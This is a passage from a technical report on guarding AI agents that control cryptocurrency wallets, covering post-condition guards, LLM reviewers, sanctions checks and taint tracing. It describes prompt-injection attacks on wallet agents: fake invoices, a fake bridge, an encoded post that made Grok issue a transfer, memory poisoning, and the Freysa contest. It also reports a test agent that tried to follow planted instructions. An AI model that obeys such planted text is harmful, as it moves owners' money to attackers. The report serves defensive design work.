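The owner's smart-contract wallet then records the balances, runs the calls and tests the conditions in one transaction, so no other transaction can run in between. If a condition fails, the wallet reverts everything, including any allowance the draft had set.

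For the tests over many prices, the guard uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver searches for prices and an outcome that would break the rule. If none exist, the rule holds throughout the band. If the solver finds some, the guard can report them as its reason for refusing, for example by listing the exact prices at which a draft would lose $3,458.

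Ghosh concedes that the present rule doesn't need a solver. The worst case always combines the lowest accepted outcome with the least favourable prices, so ordinary code could find it by checking a few combinations. A solver would be useful for policies in which prices move together or one limit covers several assets.

### The limit on losses

The limit allows for ordinary trading costs but not for giving money away. Let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's balance of asset a, pₐ its price, and πₐ the amount credited as payments to listed payees. The unexplained loss L and the value sent out V are:

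L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ

V = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ) pₐ

A draft passes if

L ≤ sV + f

where s is the permitted percentage loss and f a fixed amount. Ghosh set s to 3% and f to $25. A session budget also applies. The losses so far plus L may not exceed $5,000.

In the running example, the wallet sends 500 USDC and receives 0.1994 ETH, worth $498.50 at $2,500 per ETH. The loss L is therefore $1.50, and the limit is 0.03 × $500 + $25 = $40. With a tolerance of 1%, the swap reverts if the wallet would receive less than 0.1974 ETH. The table gives the losses to the nearest 50 cents. The least favourable prices in the band are $1.005 for USDC and $2,487.50 for ETH.

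| Outcome | Loss at the reference prices | Loss at the least favourable prices |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated: 0.1994 ETH | $1.50 | $6.50 |
| Lowest accepted: 0.1974 ETH | $6.50 | $11.50 |
| Limit | $40 | $40 |

Even the worst accepted outcome at the worst prices costs much less than $40, so the guard signs. The draft's minimum of 0.198 ETH is slightly stricter and still applies. The guard's condition matters when the model has lowered or omitted that minimum. Ghosh included ten harmless swaps with a minimum of zero, and the guard could pass all ten because it added its own minimum.

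With the extra transfer of 1,000 USDC, the loss rises to $1,001.50, while the limit rises only to $70, so the guard refuses the draft. If the transfer appears only at execution because someone has changed a contract, the wallet's USDC falls by more than 500 and the transaction reverts.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Let c be the list of lowest balance changes that the wallet accepts. In the example, c is −500 for USDC, +0.1974 for ETH, and zero for every other asset with a price. Ghosh's theorem has two premises. The solver must have proved, for every set of prices p in the band and every outcome Δ at least as good as c, that

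L(Δ, p) ≤ sV(c, p) + f

and that the session's earlier losses plus L(Δ, p) stay within the budget. The wallet must then have executed the signed call without reverting.

If both conditions hold, the actual outcome stays within the loss limit and the budget at every price in the band. Each credited payee has received at least the credited amount, each checked allowance is within its cap, and each contract that the guard checked still has the same owner. All of this holds whatever changed on the chain between simulation and execution.

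A call that completes has passed the wallet's tests, so its outcome is at least as good as c, and the solver has already covered every such outcome. The formula uses V at the lowest accepted outcome instead of the actual one, so the proof must also show that a better outcome stays acceptable. If the wallet does better than c by $10, the loss falls by $10 but the permitted loss falls by at most 30 cents, so an improvement can't make an acceptable outcome unacceptable.

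The theorem also relies on five assumptions:

- The model can't obtain a signature without the guard, and the guard's own code is correct.
- The wallet's contract tests the conditions correctly.
- The tokens' contracts report balances truthfully.
- The true price of each asset lies within the band.
- The policy expresses what the owner wants.

The assumption about prices can fail without any attack on the wallet. Suppose the market price of ETH falls to $2,000 while the guard's reference price stays at $2,500. The $500 swap should now return about 0.25 ETH. If a dishonest pool pays only 0.1994 ETH, the swap still passes because the guard calculates a loss of $1.50, but the owner has lost about $100. If the market price rises instead, the guard rejects fair trades because it undervalues the ETH they return.

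### How much a slow drain can take

The $40 limit is 8% of a $500 trade, so a dishonest pool could take nearly 8% of every swap without breaking the rule. The post-conditions would not prevent this, because the guard derives them from the simulated payout. Only the session budget would stop the losses, after 125 swaps at $40 each. The test over the price band is a little stricter and would limit the pool to less than about $35 a swap, but the losses could still continue for about 140 swaps before the budget ran out.

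The fixed $25 makes up most of the $40 limit and removes the protection entirely for very small trades. A draft that sends $25 worth of USDC to an unfamiliar contract and receives nothing satisfies the rule, because its limit is $25.75. About 200 such drafts would exhaust the budget.

These settings suit the wallet in Ghosh's test, which held about $1.85 million. On a $100,000 trade, the fixed $25 barely matters, and a $5,000 budget is less than 0.3% of the wallet. But an owner with 3,000 USDC could lose all of it before the budget ran out.

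A lower budget would stop a drain sooner but would also interrupt honest trading, because fees and price impact count as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 random harmless transactions each, with pool prices returning to the reference price after every transaction. The guard passed 183 of the 200. The budget caused nine refusals in three of the sessions, beginning after 23 to 31 transactions. The guard also refused four swaps because they moved the price too much, and it correctly refused four drafts that tried to withdraw more than the wallet held. The other 13 refusals were mistaken, a rate of 6.5%, compared with 2.5% in the main test. When pool prices didn't return to the reference price, only 155 transactions passed.

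Ghosh suggests tying the budget to trading volume or to expected costs. If the budget were $50 plus $3 (about twice the normal cost) for each swap of 500 USDC, a drain of $40 per swap would fail at the second swap, and a drain of $5 per swap would fail after taking $125 over 25 swaps. An attacker who took less than the normal variation in trading costs could continue indefinitely, but would earn very little from a wallet of this size.

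### Results against other guards

Ghosh's suite has 260 scenarios, with ten variants for each of 14 attack families and 12 families of harmless activity. A scenario counts as harmful if, with no guard, more than $1 reaches an attacker or is destroyed, or if the wallet's investment vault changes owner. This definition doesn't depend on any guard's policy. Of the 140 attacks, 50 rely on state drift.

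The allowlist in the comparison limits contracts, functions, recipients and allowance holders. The "simulation only" guard attaches no post-conditions, but it applies the same structural rules and loss limit as Proof-Gated Signing, so it is much stronger than an ordinary wallet preview.

| Guard | Drift attacks prevented, of 50 | Other attacks prevented, of 90 | All attacks prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Attackers' total gain |
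|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 10 | 90 | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation only | 0 | 81 | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 50 | 81 | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The post-conditions account for the whole difference between the last two guards. Without drift, the two guards perform identically and miss the same nine slow drains. The simulation-only guard misses every drift attack because its simulation is accurate when it runs, but the transaction then behaves differently at execution.

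The allowlist prevented every attack that didn't involve drift, including the slow drains, because those attacks used contracts or recipients outside the list. It would fail against a slow drain through a listed exchange. It stopped ten drift attacks only because the upgradeable contract in them was also unlisted. Its strictness also made it refuse all ten honest swaps on an unlisted pool and all ten large swaps on a smaller pool.

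The ranking depends on how common drift attacks are. They make up 36% of the attacks in the suite. If they made up 5%, and each guard kept the same success rates against drift attacks and against other attacks, the allowlist would prevent 96% of attacks, Proof-Gated Signing 90.5%, and simulation 85.5%. An owner who can accept an allowlist's refusals should use it with Proof-Gated Signing, because the two together would have stopped all 140 attacks in this suite while passing 83.3% of the harmless scenarios.

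Post-conditions cancelled 40 of the 50 drift attacks on the chain. In ten of these, the wallet was paying someone in a token whose owner raised the transfer fee to between 30% and 90% after the check. The wallet sent the intended amount, so its balance looked correct, but the payee would have received only 10% to 70% of that amount. Only the condition on the amount the payee receives detected this. When Ghosh removed that condition, all ten attacks succeeded.

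In the other ten drift attacks, a sandwich trader read the guard's conditions in the public queue and searched for a profitable trade within them. None existed, because the pool's 0.3% fee on each of the attacker's two trades exceeded the gain that the 1% tolerance allowed. Without a guard, the same attacker made between $13,300 and $32,300 per scenario. In other pools, an attacker might take up to about 1% of what the wallet receives, or $5 in the running example. A smaller tolerance reduces this loss but makes honest swaps fail more often when prices move.

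The guard refused three of the 120 harmless scenarios, all large swaps of about $100,000 to $117,000. Their costs were between 2.2% and 2.6%, below the 3% limit, but exceeded the limit at the least favourable prices in the band.

The additional checks used a median of about 41,000 units of gas, raising the median transaction's total from 89,900 units to 131,000. At the gas price assumed in the previous section, this adds about 20 cents to the cost of the running example. The decision took a median of 163 milliseconds on a local test node.

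Ghosh is the paper's only author and designed both the guard and the attacks. The confidence interval of 88% to 97% around the prevention rate covers chance variation within the suite, so it doesn't show how the guard would handle attacks designed by someone else. The pools are simplified, the reference prices never change, and scripts carry out the attacks at fixed moments. Rerunning all the tests gave identical results, which shows only that the code is deterministic. There appears to be no independent replication or published reply.

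Ghosh also did not measure how often real transactions drift. The test of Pan and colleagues' feasibility checker also used artificial transactions, so it can't show this either. Post-conditions are needed because of how blockchains work, but the share of real losses they would prevent is still unknown.

### What the conditions do not cover

The loss calculation excludes assets without a price. The guard rejects drafts that move unpriced tokens, which is safe but prevents an owner from buying a newly created token that has no price. The guard also doesn't track unique tokens, such as digital artworks, or investments whose value it can't read as a balance.

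The guarantee also does not cover signed messages such as permits, because they take effect without the wallet running its tests. The engine has to control them separately.

This guard cannot distinguish a theft from a transfer through a legitimate bridge, which takes tokens on one chain and releases them on another. If the owner sends 500 USDC through a bridge, nothing arrives in the same transaction, so the guard counts a $500 loss, which exceeds its $40 limit. In the test, the guard correctly blocked all ten deposits to a fake bridge, but it would also block deposits to a real one. The owner would have to list trusted bridges, and protection against fakes would then depend on the accuracy of that list.

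Proving that a transaction complies with a weak policy does not make the transaction safe. The guard restricts leftover allowances only for untrusted addresses, so in the running example it would let a trusted exchange keep an unlimited allowance over the owner's USDC. Ghosh counts this as harmless, and the guard passed all ten such scenarios. An owner who wants exact allowances needs an additional rule.

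The conditions on allowances cover only allowances that the guard detected in the simulation or earlier in the session, so a contract that creates one only at execution could avoid them. An attacker can also make a transaction fail repeatedly by moving the price. This wastes gas and delays the trade, but it doesn't let the attacker take more money than the conditions allow.

These conditions protect the wallet only if the model has no other way to spend from it. Ghosh's test wallet also has an ordinary function that runs calls without conditions, so a model with access to the key could bypass every check. Ghosh proposes adding a validation rule so that the wallet accepts only guarded calls.

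### Post-conditions built into a blockchain

On some chains, an owner can attach such conditions without a special wallet. The documentation for the Stacks blockchain describes post-conditions that the network itself enforces. In its example, a person agrees to donate 5 STX, the chain's currency, but the contract tries to take 100. The network cancels the transaction because the signed condition allows exactly 5.

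By default, Stacks also cancels a transaction that moves any asset the conditions don't mention. A newer setting applies this rule only to the signer's account, which suits swaps that move tokens through several contracts. An equivalent setting on Ethereum would stop the extra transfer of 1,000 USDC even if no one had predicted it.

But these conditions cover only what an account sends. They can't guarantee that the owner receives tokens, as Hiro's guide for Stacks developers, *post conditions*, explains. In the running example, such a condition could cap the payment at 500 USDC but couldn't ensure that the owner received 0.1974 ETH, so the swap would still need a minimum output. The developer of the website or application usually writes the conditions, so for an AI agent the safety engine should write or check them.

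*EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader check for Ethereum. A transaction could end with read-only code, called an assertion, that inspects every balance, stored value and piece of contract code the transaction changed. If the assertion failed, the network would undo the transaction's main calls but still charge for the gas, so that attackers couldn't make it do large amounts of work for free.

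Assertions could close some gaps in Ghosh's guard. They would have access to all the changes, so they could detect an allowance that appeared only at execution, or check that only the expected balances changed in the owner's account. They would still need correct limits. Forshtat and colleagues warn that the transaction's calls run before the assertion and could manipulate a price it reads. The minimum of 0.1974 ETH should therefore be part of the signed data, as it is in Ghosh's design.

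Because the proposal doesn't make assertions compulsory, an account that depends on them would also have to reject transactions without one. Assertions create another problem when a sponsor pays for the gas. In a forum discussion titled *EIP-7906*, one developer points out that a user could repay the sponsor in tokens and then make their own assertion fail. The network would cancel the repayment, but the sponsor would still have paid for the gas.

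The proposal is still a draft. *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) lists it as under consideration, but not scheduled, for Hegotá, a future Ethereum upgrade. In *Hegotá is for Hardness*, the developers of Geth, a program for running Ethereum nodes, place it in their highest category and consider it one of the most critical security improvements to Ethereum.

Other projects make a wallet or network check transactions against rules. Phylax Systems' *PhEvm* describes tools that let assertions compare the chain's state before and after a transaction. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines a wallet for AI agents that executes a transaction only with cryptographic proof that the action complies with the owner's policy. A proof that covers the draft's calls but not their results does not protect against drift.

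No assertion can control what happens in a different transaction, so an engine that adopts post-conditions still has to find and cancel old allowances.

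## Language models as reviewers of transactions

A model reviewer is a second language model that approves or rejects draft transactions. It may catch bad drafts that pass rules, simulations and post-conditions, which all compare a draft with something written in advance. Suppose the owner writes "put 500 USDC somewhere safe" and the draft deposits the money in a vault that opened yesterday. The amount, addresses and calldata can all be correct, but a model reviewer may reject the draft because a day-old vault is a poor match for "safe".

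### What the reviewer reads

Ordinary code usually prepares the reviewer's input, which consists of the owner's request, the decoded calls and sometimes the simulated effects. The code also replaces known addresses with names. The reviewer then returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. In the running example, the reviewer would read that the owner asked to swap 500 USDC for ETH, that the draft gives a listed exchange an allowance of 500 USDC, and that the owner's address will receive at least 0.198 ETH.

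Code can make every comparison in that example more reliably than a model can. A reviewing model is more useful when the request is vague, or when each setting is permitted but the combination is unwise. Its input should leave out the drafting model's explanation, which an attacker may have influenced.

### A reviewer tested on 120 scenarios

Ghosh tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a reviewer alongside Proof-Gated Signing, the guard described in the previous section. The model reviewed 60 harmful and 60 harmless scenarios, with the transactions shuffled into batches of about 48. One version of the reviewer received the owner's task and the decoded calls, and the other also received the simulated effects. Each version prevented 35 of the 60 attacks, while Proof-Gated Signing prevented 56.

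The two versions caught different attacks, however. The table lists the families of scenarios in which the reviewer made mistakes.

| Scenario | Right answer | Correct without simulation, of 5 | Correct with simulation, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice paid to the attacker | Deny | 3 | 3 |
| Payment to a look-alike address | Deny | 3 | 3 |
| Swap in a fake pool | Deny | 1 | 5 |
| Swap with no minimum, then a sandwich trade | Deny | 5 | 4 |
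| Swap in a pool whose code changes after the check | Deny | 3 | 0 |
| Sale of a token whose fee rises after the check | Deny | 0 | 0 |
| Deposit in a fake bridge | Deny | 0 | 0 |
| Slow drain | Deny | 0 | 0 |
| Swap with no minimum, nobody attacking | Allow | 0 | 4 |
| Large swap with a high price impact | Allow | 1 | 5 |

Without simulation, the reviewer refused every swap that lacked a minimum output, because it couldn't tell which of them an attacker would target. Some of these swaps were about to suffer a sandwich attack, a danger that simulated effects don't show, but nobody attacked the other five.

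The simulation helped most with the fake pool, which quoted a fair price but paid out 1% of it. It made the reviewer worse at judging the pool whose owner later replaced its code. The reviewer had approved two of those five swaps from the calls alone, and approved all five after seeing a clean simulation. With so few scenarios, chance could explain the difference. Another plausible explanation is that the simulation ran before the code changed, so its result was accurate only for the old code. An engine could at least show the reviewer that the pool's administrator can replace the code.

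Both versions allowed every deposit into the fake bridge, because a deposit into a real bridge looks the same. Both versions also approved two of the five payments to the attacker and two of the five to a look-alike address. A list of approved payees would have stopped all ten payments.

In this test, the reviewer would have added nothing to the guard's total, although Ghosh calls the two complementary. The guard missed only four attacks, all slow drains, and the reviewer allowed every slow drain. The reviewer would have been more useful alongside an allowlist. The allowlist prevented 50 of the 60 attacks but missed all five sandwich trades, so adding the reviewer without simulation would have raised the total to 55.

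The reviewer refused nine of the 60 harmless scenarios without simulation and one with it. If only one draft in a thousand is harmful, as in the earlier illustration, the reviewer without simulation would refuse about 260 harmless drafts for every harmful one it stopped. The test deliberately included harmless swaps that looked risky, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be much lower in ordinary use. Using another model or giving the same model different instructions could also change the results.

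### Agents that read planted instructions

The same paper reports 20 episodes in which an agent operated a wallet on a test chain. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku each performed ten tasks, six of which included material planted by an attacker. In eight of the 12 episodes with planted material, the model didn't do what the attacker wanted. Both models ignored a false invoice and a promoted fake pool. When a quoting tool's output included a demand for a fee, Opus made the swap without paying, while Haiku abandoned the task.

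Both models proposed a deposit into a fake bridge they found in the documentation. The guard and the allowlist each refused it. Haiku reported that it also tried to follow two other injections, including one to transfer ownership of a contract. A safety filter in the software running the agent blocked those attempts before they reached the guard. The agents knew they were working on a research testbed, which may have made them more careful.

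The fake bridge got past the models that drafted transactions and, in the scripted test, past the reviewer too. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks independently, together they miss only 1%. But if neither model has a way to tell a real bridge from a fake one, both will miss the same attacks, so the second adds much less protection than this calculation suggests.

### An attacker with 25 attempts

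That reviewer gave one answer per draft, but a real attacker can often try again. In *When LLMs Guard a Wallet*, published by the company Crow Tech in May 2026, Alonso tested how well models resist repeated persuasion. The study paired each of 25 attacking models with each of 25 guardian models three times, for 1,875 trials. The guardians had instructions never to transfer anything out of a simulated wallet. In each trial, the attacker could make up to 25 attempts, with at most 200 words per message.

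Technical errors stopped 41 trials, and the study reran them. The final results were:

| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The guardian attempted a transfer | 107 | 5.7% |
| The guardian marked its own reply as showing unsafe intent | 1,040 | 55.5% |
| The guardian held out for all its attempts | 724 | 38.6% |
| Incomplete | 4 | 0.2% |

A fixed rule in ordinary code blocked all 107 attempted transfers.

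Alonso reports the sum of the top two rows, 61%, only as a "composite signal", not as the rate at which attackers defeated the guardians, because no independent judge confirmed the guardians' assessments of themselves. The companion article, also titled *When LLMs Guard a Wallet*, explains that a guardian could mark its reply as unsafe even when the visible text looked like a refusal. It also ranks the guardians. GPT 5 Nano, a small model, resisted attack in every trial, while the far more capable Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only 44%. The ranking may partly reflect how each model filled in the form.

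The 5.7% figure could still be too low. A trial ended when the guardian marked its own reply as unsafe, and some of those guardians might have attempted a transfer if the attacker had continued.

The study used no real money, and a model that held out for 25 attempts might still fail on a later one. The study also tested obedience to a rule that code can enforce completely without a model, which was never to let money leave the wallet. The results are therefore little evidence of how well a model would make the judgements for which a reviewer might be worth having.

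### Rules and a model in one graph

An engine can also give the model only the questions that code can't answer. *Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security* (Yao, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Arbiter that divides the decision into a graph of small checks, where a check can wait for the results of earlier ones. Code verifies details such as address formats, decimals and the structure of the calls. A model, GPT-4o, looks for problems such as settings that contradict the request or wording that seems manipulative. If any critical check fails, Arbiter rejects the transaction at once, and no later answer can reverse that decision.

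To test it, Yao and colleagues built 18,000 pairs of requests and transactions from June 2025 activity on Uniswap, CoW Protocol and Compound, a lending service. In 4,500 pairs the transaction was acceptable. The other 13,500 contained a deliberate fault, such as a substituted token, a smaller amount or an expired deadline. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Method | Compound | CoW Protocol | Uniswap |
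|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 97.4% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o, asked once | 64.3% | 61.5% | 69.2% |
| Rules only | 44.1% | 83.2% | 66.1% |

Three-quarters of the pairs were faulty, so a program that rejected everything would have scored about 75%, better than the model alone on all three services. The model often got technical facts and numbers wrong. Asking it to work through five steps made its decisions slightly worse on Compound and CoW Protocol, because an error in one step carried over to the next.

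Arbiter's scores are much better, but they come from its designers' own dataset. Most faults in it were made by changing one property of a real transaction, and models wrote the requests under instructions to copy every amount exactly. In practice, owners are less precise and attackers can study the checks. Even under these test conditions, Arbiter refused 9.4% of the acceptable CoW Protocol orders. It took five to seven seconds per decision, during which prices can move. Designing the graph for each new service also takes weeks of expert work.

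Some of the labels are also debatable. One request in the faulty set asks to withdraw USDC through a private channel and skip slippage checks. The transaction does make the withdrawal, so the request appears to be in that set because of its suspicious wording. But an owner may use a private channel to avoid sandwich trades. A reviewer that judges tone will sometimes refuse legitimate requests because their wording resembles an attacker's.

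### When a model's reply becomes an order

Bankr is a trading service that accepts instructions in ordinary language on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. The account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had one of these wallets. In May 2026, an attacker posted an encoded message, Grok responded with a transfer instruction, and Bankr carried it out. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000.

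Bankr treated Grok's published text as permission to spend, so nobody had to steal a key. Such text is a poor basis for authorizing payments because a chatbot will decode or repeat text for strangers. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that, according to a Bankr developer, an earlier version of the software ignored replies from Grok, but the company lost this safeguard in a rewrite. Bankr has since added a stricter block.

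A reviewer that compared the draft with the request could easily have approved this transfer, because the draft matched the instruction in Grok's reply. The system lacked a check on who had the right to make the request. A limit on recipients or amounts would also have helped, even if the system had accepted the false request. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker returned 80% of the funds, but this depended on negotiation after the transfer.

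On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) estimates the loss at $170,000 or more and attributes it to the same trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. The evidence for that cause is weak, because the article relies on a post by a security firm's founder that quotes an explanation written by Bankr's own bot. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that one victim found no sign of anyone else logging in, which suggests that the attacker obtained the keys in some other way. Bankr also told victims to create new wallets with fresh seed phrases on a clean device, which would make sense after a theft of keys. The incident therefore shouldn't count as a confirmed case of prompt injection.

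The Freysa contest of November 2024 is a simpler example of a missing boundary. Participants paid to send messages to a language model that controlled a prize fund and had instructions never to release it. One of them eventually persuaded it to release the money. The model both guarded the fund and could release it, so a single mistaken decision was enough to lose the money. In the Crow Tech study, guardians made the same mistake 107 times without any transfer going through, because final approval depended on a separate rule.

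### Keeping instructions apart from data

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and other institutions, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, just as an operating system assumes that any program may be hostile. Under this approach, separate code that the model can't bypass checks every action against a written policy. The policy can't come from web pages or other outside text.

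The paper also rejects using a second model as the final check. Nobody can specify exactly which actions such a model will allow, so nobody can prove that it will enforce the policy. Attackers can also design an input that gets past both models.

One partial defence is to mark outside text so that the model treats it as data. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a reviewer that receives the user's request, the proposed action, the recent actions, the source of each value and short excerpts from any outside text that supplied a value. Tags surround the excerpts, and the reviewer has instructions to treat commands inside them as signs of an attack. For example, if the user asks to pay a bill stored in a file, the reviewer decides whether the account number came from the bill's ordinary contents or from a passage containing commands.

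This could catch a bill that contains a hidden command. It would do less against a convincing false bill that contains no command but gives the attacker's address instead of the payee's. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar limit of separation in general, where false data can change the values in an action even when the model follows no outside instruction. It also reports that persistent attackers have repeatedly got past tags and similar markings.

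Once a model has mixed information from different sources, it is difficult to track where each piece came from. Suppose the parsing layer reads "Swap 500 USDC to ETH" together with a web page about exchanges. Any field in its output, including the 500, could then reflect the web page, so a cautious engine has to treat every field as possibly written by an outsider.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that avoids much of this mixing. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model extracts information from outside text but can't take actions. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks each action against a policy. In the running example, the plan would fix the tokens, the amount and the owner's address before the second model read the web page. The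 page could supply a price but couldn't add a transfer to the plan.

The design gives less protection when the owner wants outside text to determine something important. If the owner says "Pay the invoice in my inbox", the recipient has to come from the email. The interpreter can record this, and the policy can require approval for any recipient whose address came from an email, but neither can verify that the invoice is genuine.

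A wallet's saved preferences need the same protection as its policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack in which an outside document or website planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. If a wallet's model can save "Alice's new address" after reading an email, the reviewer may later treat that address as information from the owner. Only the owner should be able to change such records.

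### A reviewer that can only refuse

Code alone isn't enough either. The same paper says that the meanings of words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context and that formal policy languages can't fully express them. It says models can help interpret them if independent code still authorises each action.

In a wallet, the reviewer may therefore add a refusal or a warning but may never permit anything the rules forbid. If P is the set of drafts that the rules permit and R is the set that the reviewer approves, the engine signs only drafts in P ∩ R. Because every signed draft must be in P, even an attacker who fully controls the reviewer's answers can't use them to get a forbidden draft signed.

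The reviewer can gain more power than anyone intended. For example, if the policy requires the owner's approval for payments above $1,000, a developer might skip that step whenever the reviewer finds nothing suspicious. The reviewer can then permit a $5,000 payment that the rules alone would have held for the owner's approval. Raising a spending cap because a reviewer is in place has a similar effect.

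Some payment systems are designed to let a model decide whether to release a payment. Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, which holds a buyer's payment until an evaluator agent decides whether the seller has delivered the work. The evaluator can settle questions that no simple rule covers, but a compromised evaluator could release the payment when the seller has delivered nothing. A cap on each payment would limit the loss but would not make the evaluator's judgement more reliable.

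Refusals can also cause losses. An attacker who can influence the reviewer might cause it to block a call that cancels a dangerous allowance, leaving the money exposed. The engine can prevent this by letting a few protective calls, such as setting an allowance to zero on a vetted token contract, skip the reviewer. Code can recognise these calls exactly, and they give nobody new access to the owner's money.

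## Requests that would harm other people

Suppose the 500 USDC in the running example is stolen, and the thief types "Swap 500 USDC to ETH". The draft still matches the request, the amount is still below the cap, and the simulation still shows 0.1994 ETH reaching the owner's address with no allowance left over. Post-conditions would also protect the thief from a sandwich trade.

Thieves have good reason to want this swap, because Circle can freeze USDC at any address, but ETH has no issuer that could freeze it. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist*, Circle and three other companies froze about $2.67 billion in stolen stablecoins, tokens that track a currency. The attacker still held ETH and bitcoin worth about $2.4 billion. The FBI blames a North Korean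 group it calls TraderTraitor, and Associated Press' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) reports that the group was converting the proceeds mainly into ETH.

Other harmful requests look just as ordinary. A payment to a sanctioned supplier is a plain transfer. A launderer who splits 20,000 USDC into 80 transfers of 250 USDC stays under any sensible cap per transaction, and a daily cap only slows the laundering. Someone launching a scam token asks the wallet to publish a contract that works as designed, and the victims lose their money later in transactions they sign themselves.

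Simulation can help a little with the scam token. The engine can publish the contract on the copy of the chain, then have a stranger's address buy the token and try to sell it. If the sale fails, the token is a trap. This test misses a creator who changes the rules later or withdraws the pool's reserves. In the other cases, the engine needs outside information about the recipient or the money.

### Matching addresses against official lists

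The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of sanctioned people and organisations, with some of their blockchain addresses. To check a payment against the list, the engine needs a current copy and every address that receives money in the simulation. The comparison is exact, and the owner's device can make it without revealing the payment to anyone.

An exact match between an address and a sanctions list is rarely wrong unless the list is out of date. OFAC removed Tornado Cash, a service that hides the link between sender and recipient, from its list in March 2025, so a wallet with an older copy would still refuse lawful payments.

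Misses are much more common, because a sanctioned person can create a new address in a moment. After the Binance theft, the FBI published over 600 Ethereum addresses, nearly 20 Bitcoin addresses and one Solana address, according to CoinTurk's *FBI, Binance saldırısında kullanılan yüzlerce adresi açıkladı*. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, said the thieves had already used thousands of addresses and that it expected them to use tens of thousands within weeks. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, the FBI's list covered only about a third of them, though perhaps a larger share of the money.

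An owner can't get past this check by rewording the request or paying from a different wallet, but the check finds nothing if the recipient supplies a new address.

### Tracing money back to a theft

US agencies asked the industry to block transactions "with or derived from" the thieves' addresses, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. To find money derived from an address, the engine, or a company hired to do the tracing, needs a record of known thefts, the history of transfers since, and labels showing which addresses belong to exchanges and other services. It also needs a rule for accounts that mix stolen and legitimate money.

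Suppose a web designer has 3,000 USDC that she earned honestly. A client pays her another 2,000 USDC from an address that held 8,000, of which 2,000 came from a known theft. Neither of them knows about the theft. A simple exposure score for her wallet is:

exposure = stolen value attributed to the wallet / total value in the wallet

The table gives the score under three common rules for mixed money, with two cases for the last.

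| Rule for mixed money | Stolen value attributed to her wallet | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact taints the whole balance | 5,000 USDC | 100% |
| Proportional: a quarter of the client's balance was stolen, so a quarter of the payment is too | 500 USDC | 10% |
| First in, first out, if the stolen money reached the client first | 2,000 USDC | 40% |
| First in, first out, if it reached the client last | 0 | 0% |

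If the engine refuses at 5%, it blocks the designer's 500 USDC swap in three of the four cases. The result also depends on whether the engine scores her whole balance or only the money she is spending. Under the first-in, first-out rule, the 500 USDC comes from her own 3,000, so the swap contains no stolen money.

The rule that any contact taints the whole balance lets a stranger taint someone's wallet by sending it a small amount. In August 2022, soon after OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, someone used it to send 0.1 ETH each to many well-known people. The website of Aave, a lending service, then blocked some of the recipients, including the entrepreneur Justin Sun. Under the proportional rule, receiving 0.1 ETH in a wallet with 10 ETH would raise its exposure to only about 1%. But this rule lets a thief with enough legitimate money dilute the stolen part below any percentage limit.

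Tracing stolen money through pools and mixers can link innocent people to a theft. When a thief sells stolen USDC to a pool, the next person to sell ETH there may receive some of that USDC. Software that traces the USDC through the pool flags strangers, so it does better to follow the ETH that the thief received. A mixer hides which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. If 30% of the money in a mixer is stolen, the proportional rule gives every withdrawal an exposure of 30%, even one by a person who deposited their salary.

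Rewording a request has no effect on tracing. Moving the money to a new wallet doesn't remove the connection either, because the public ledger records the move. The trail becomes uncertain where money passes through a mixer, an exchange's internal accounts or a bridge that the software can't follow. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that by 22 November the tracing company Elliptic had followed $149 million of the Binance money into coinjoins, transactions in which several people combine bitcoin payments to hide who paid whom. Another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack.

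### Patterns over time

Banks look for patterns of transactions that make little sense except as concealment, such as many transfers just below a reporting threshold, or money that leaves within minutes of arriving. A safety engine can apply similar tests if it has a dated history of the owner's transactions and a baseline of what is normal for that owner.

These tests produce many false alarms. For example, a company paying 80 contractors 250 USDC each makes the same transfers as the launderer described earlier. The tests also miss people who spread their transfers beyond the period the engine examines. Ari Redbord of the tracing company TRM Labs told the Associated Press that he expected the Binance thieves to split the money and send it through smaller exchanges, perhaps over months. An engine that monitors only one of the wallets in such an operation has little evidence of it.

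Changing wallets affects this check most, because a new wallet has no history. The provider can link wallets through the owner's login, device or source of funds, but then it has to collect far more information about everyone. Rewording the request makes no difference unless the engine uses the stated purpose to explain the pattern of transactions, as it might if the user says the payments are payroll.

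### When the model refuses

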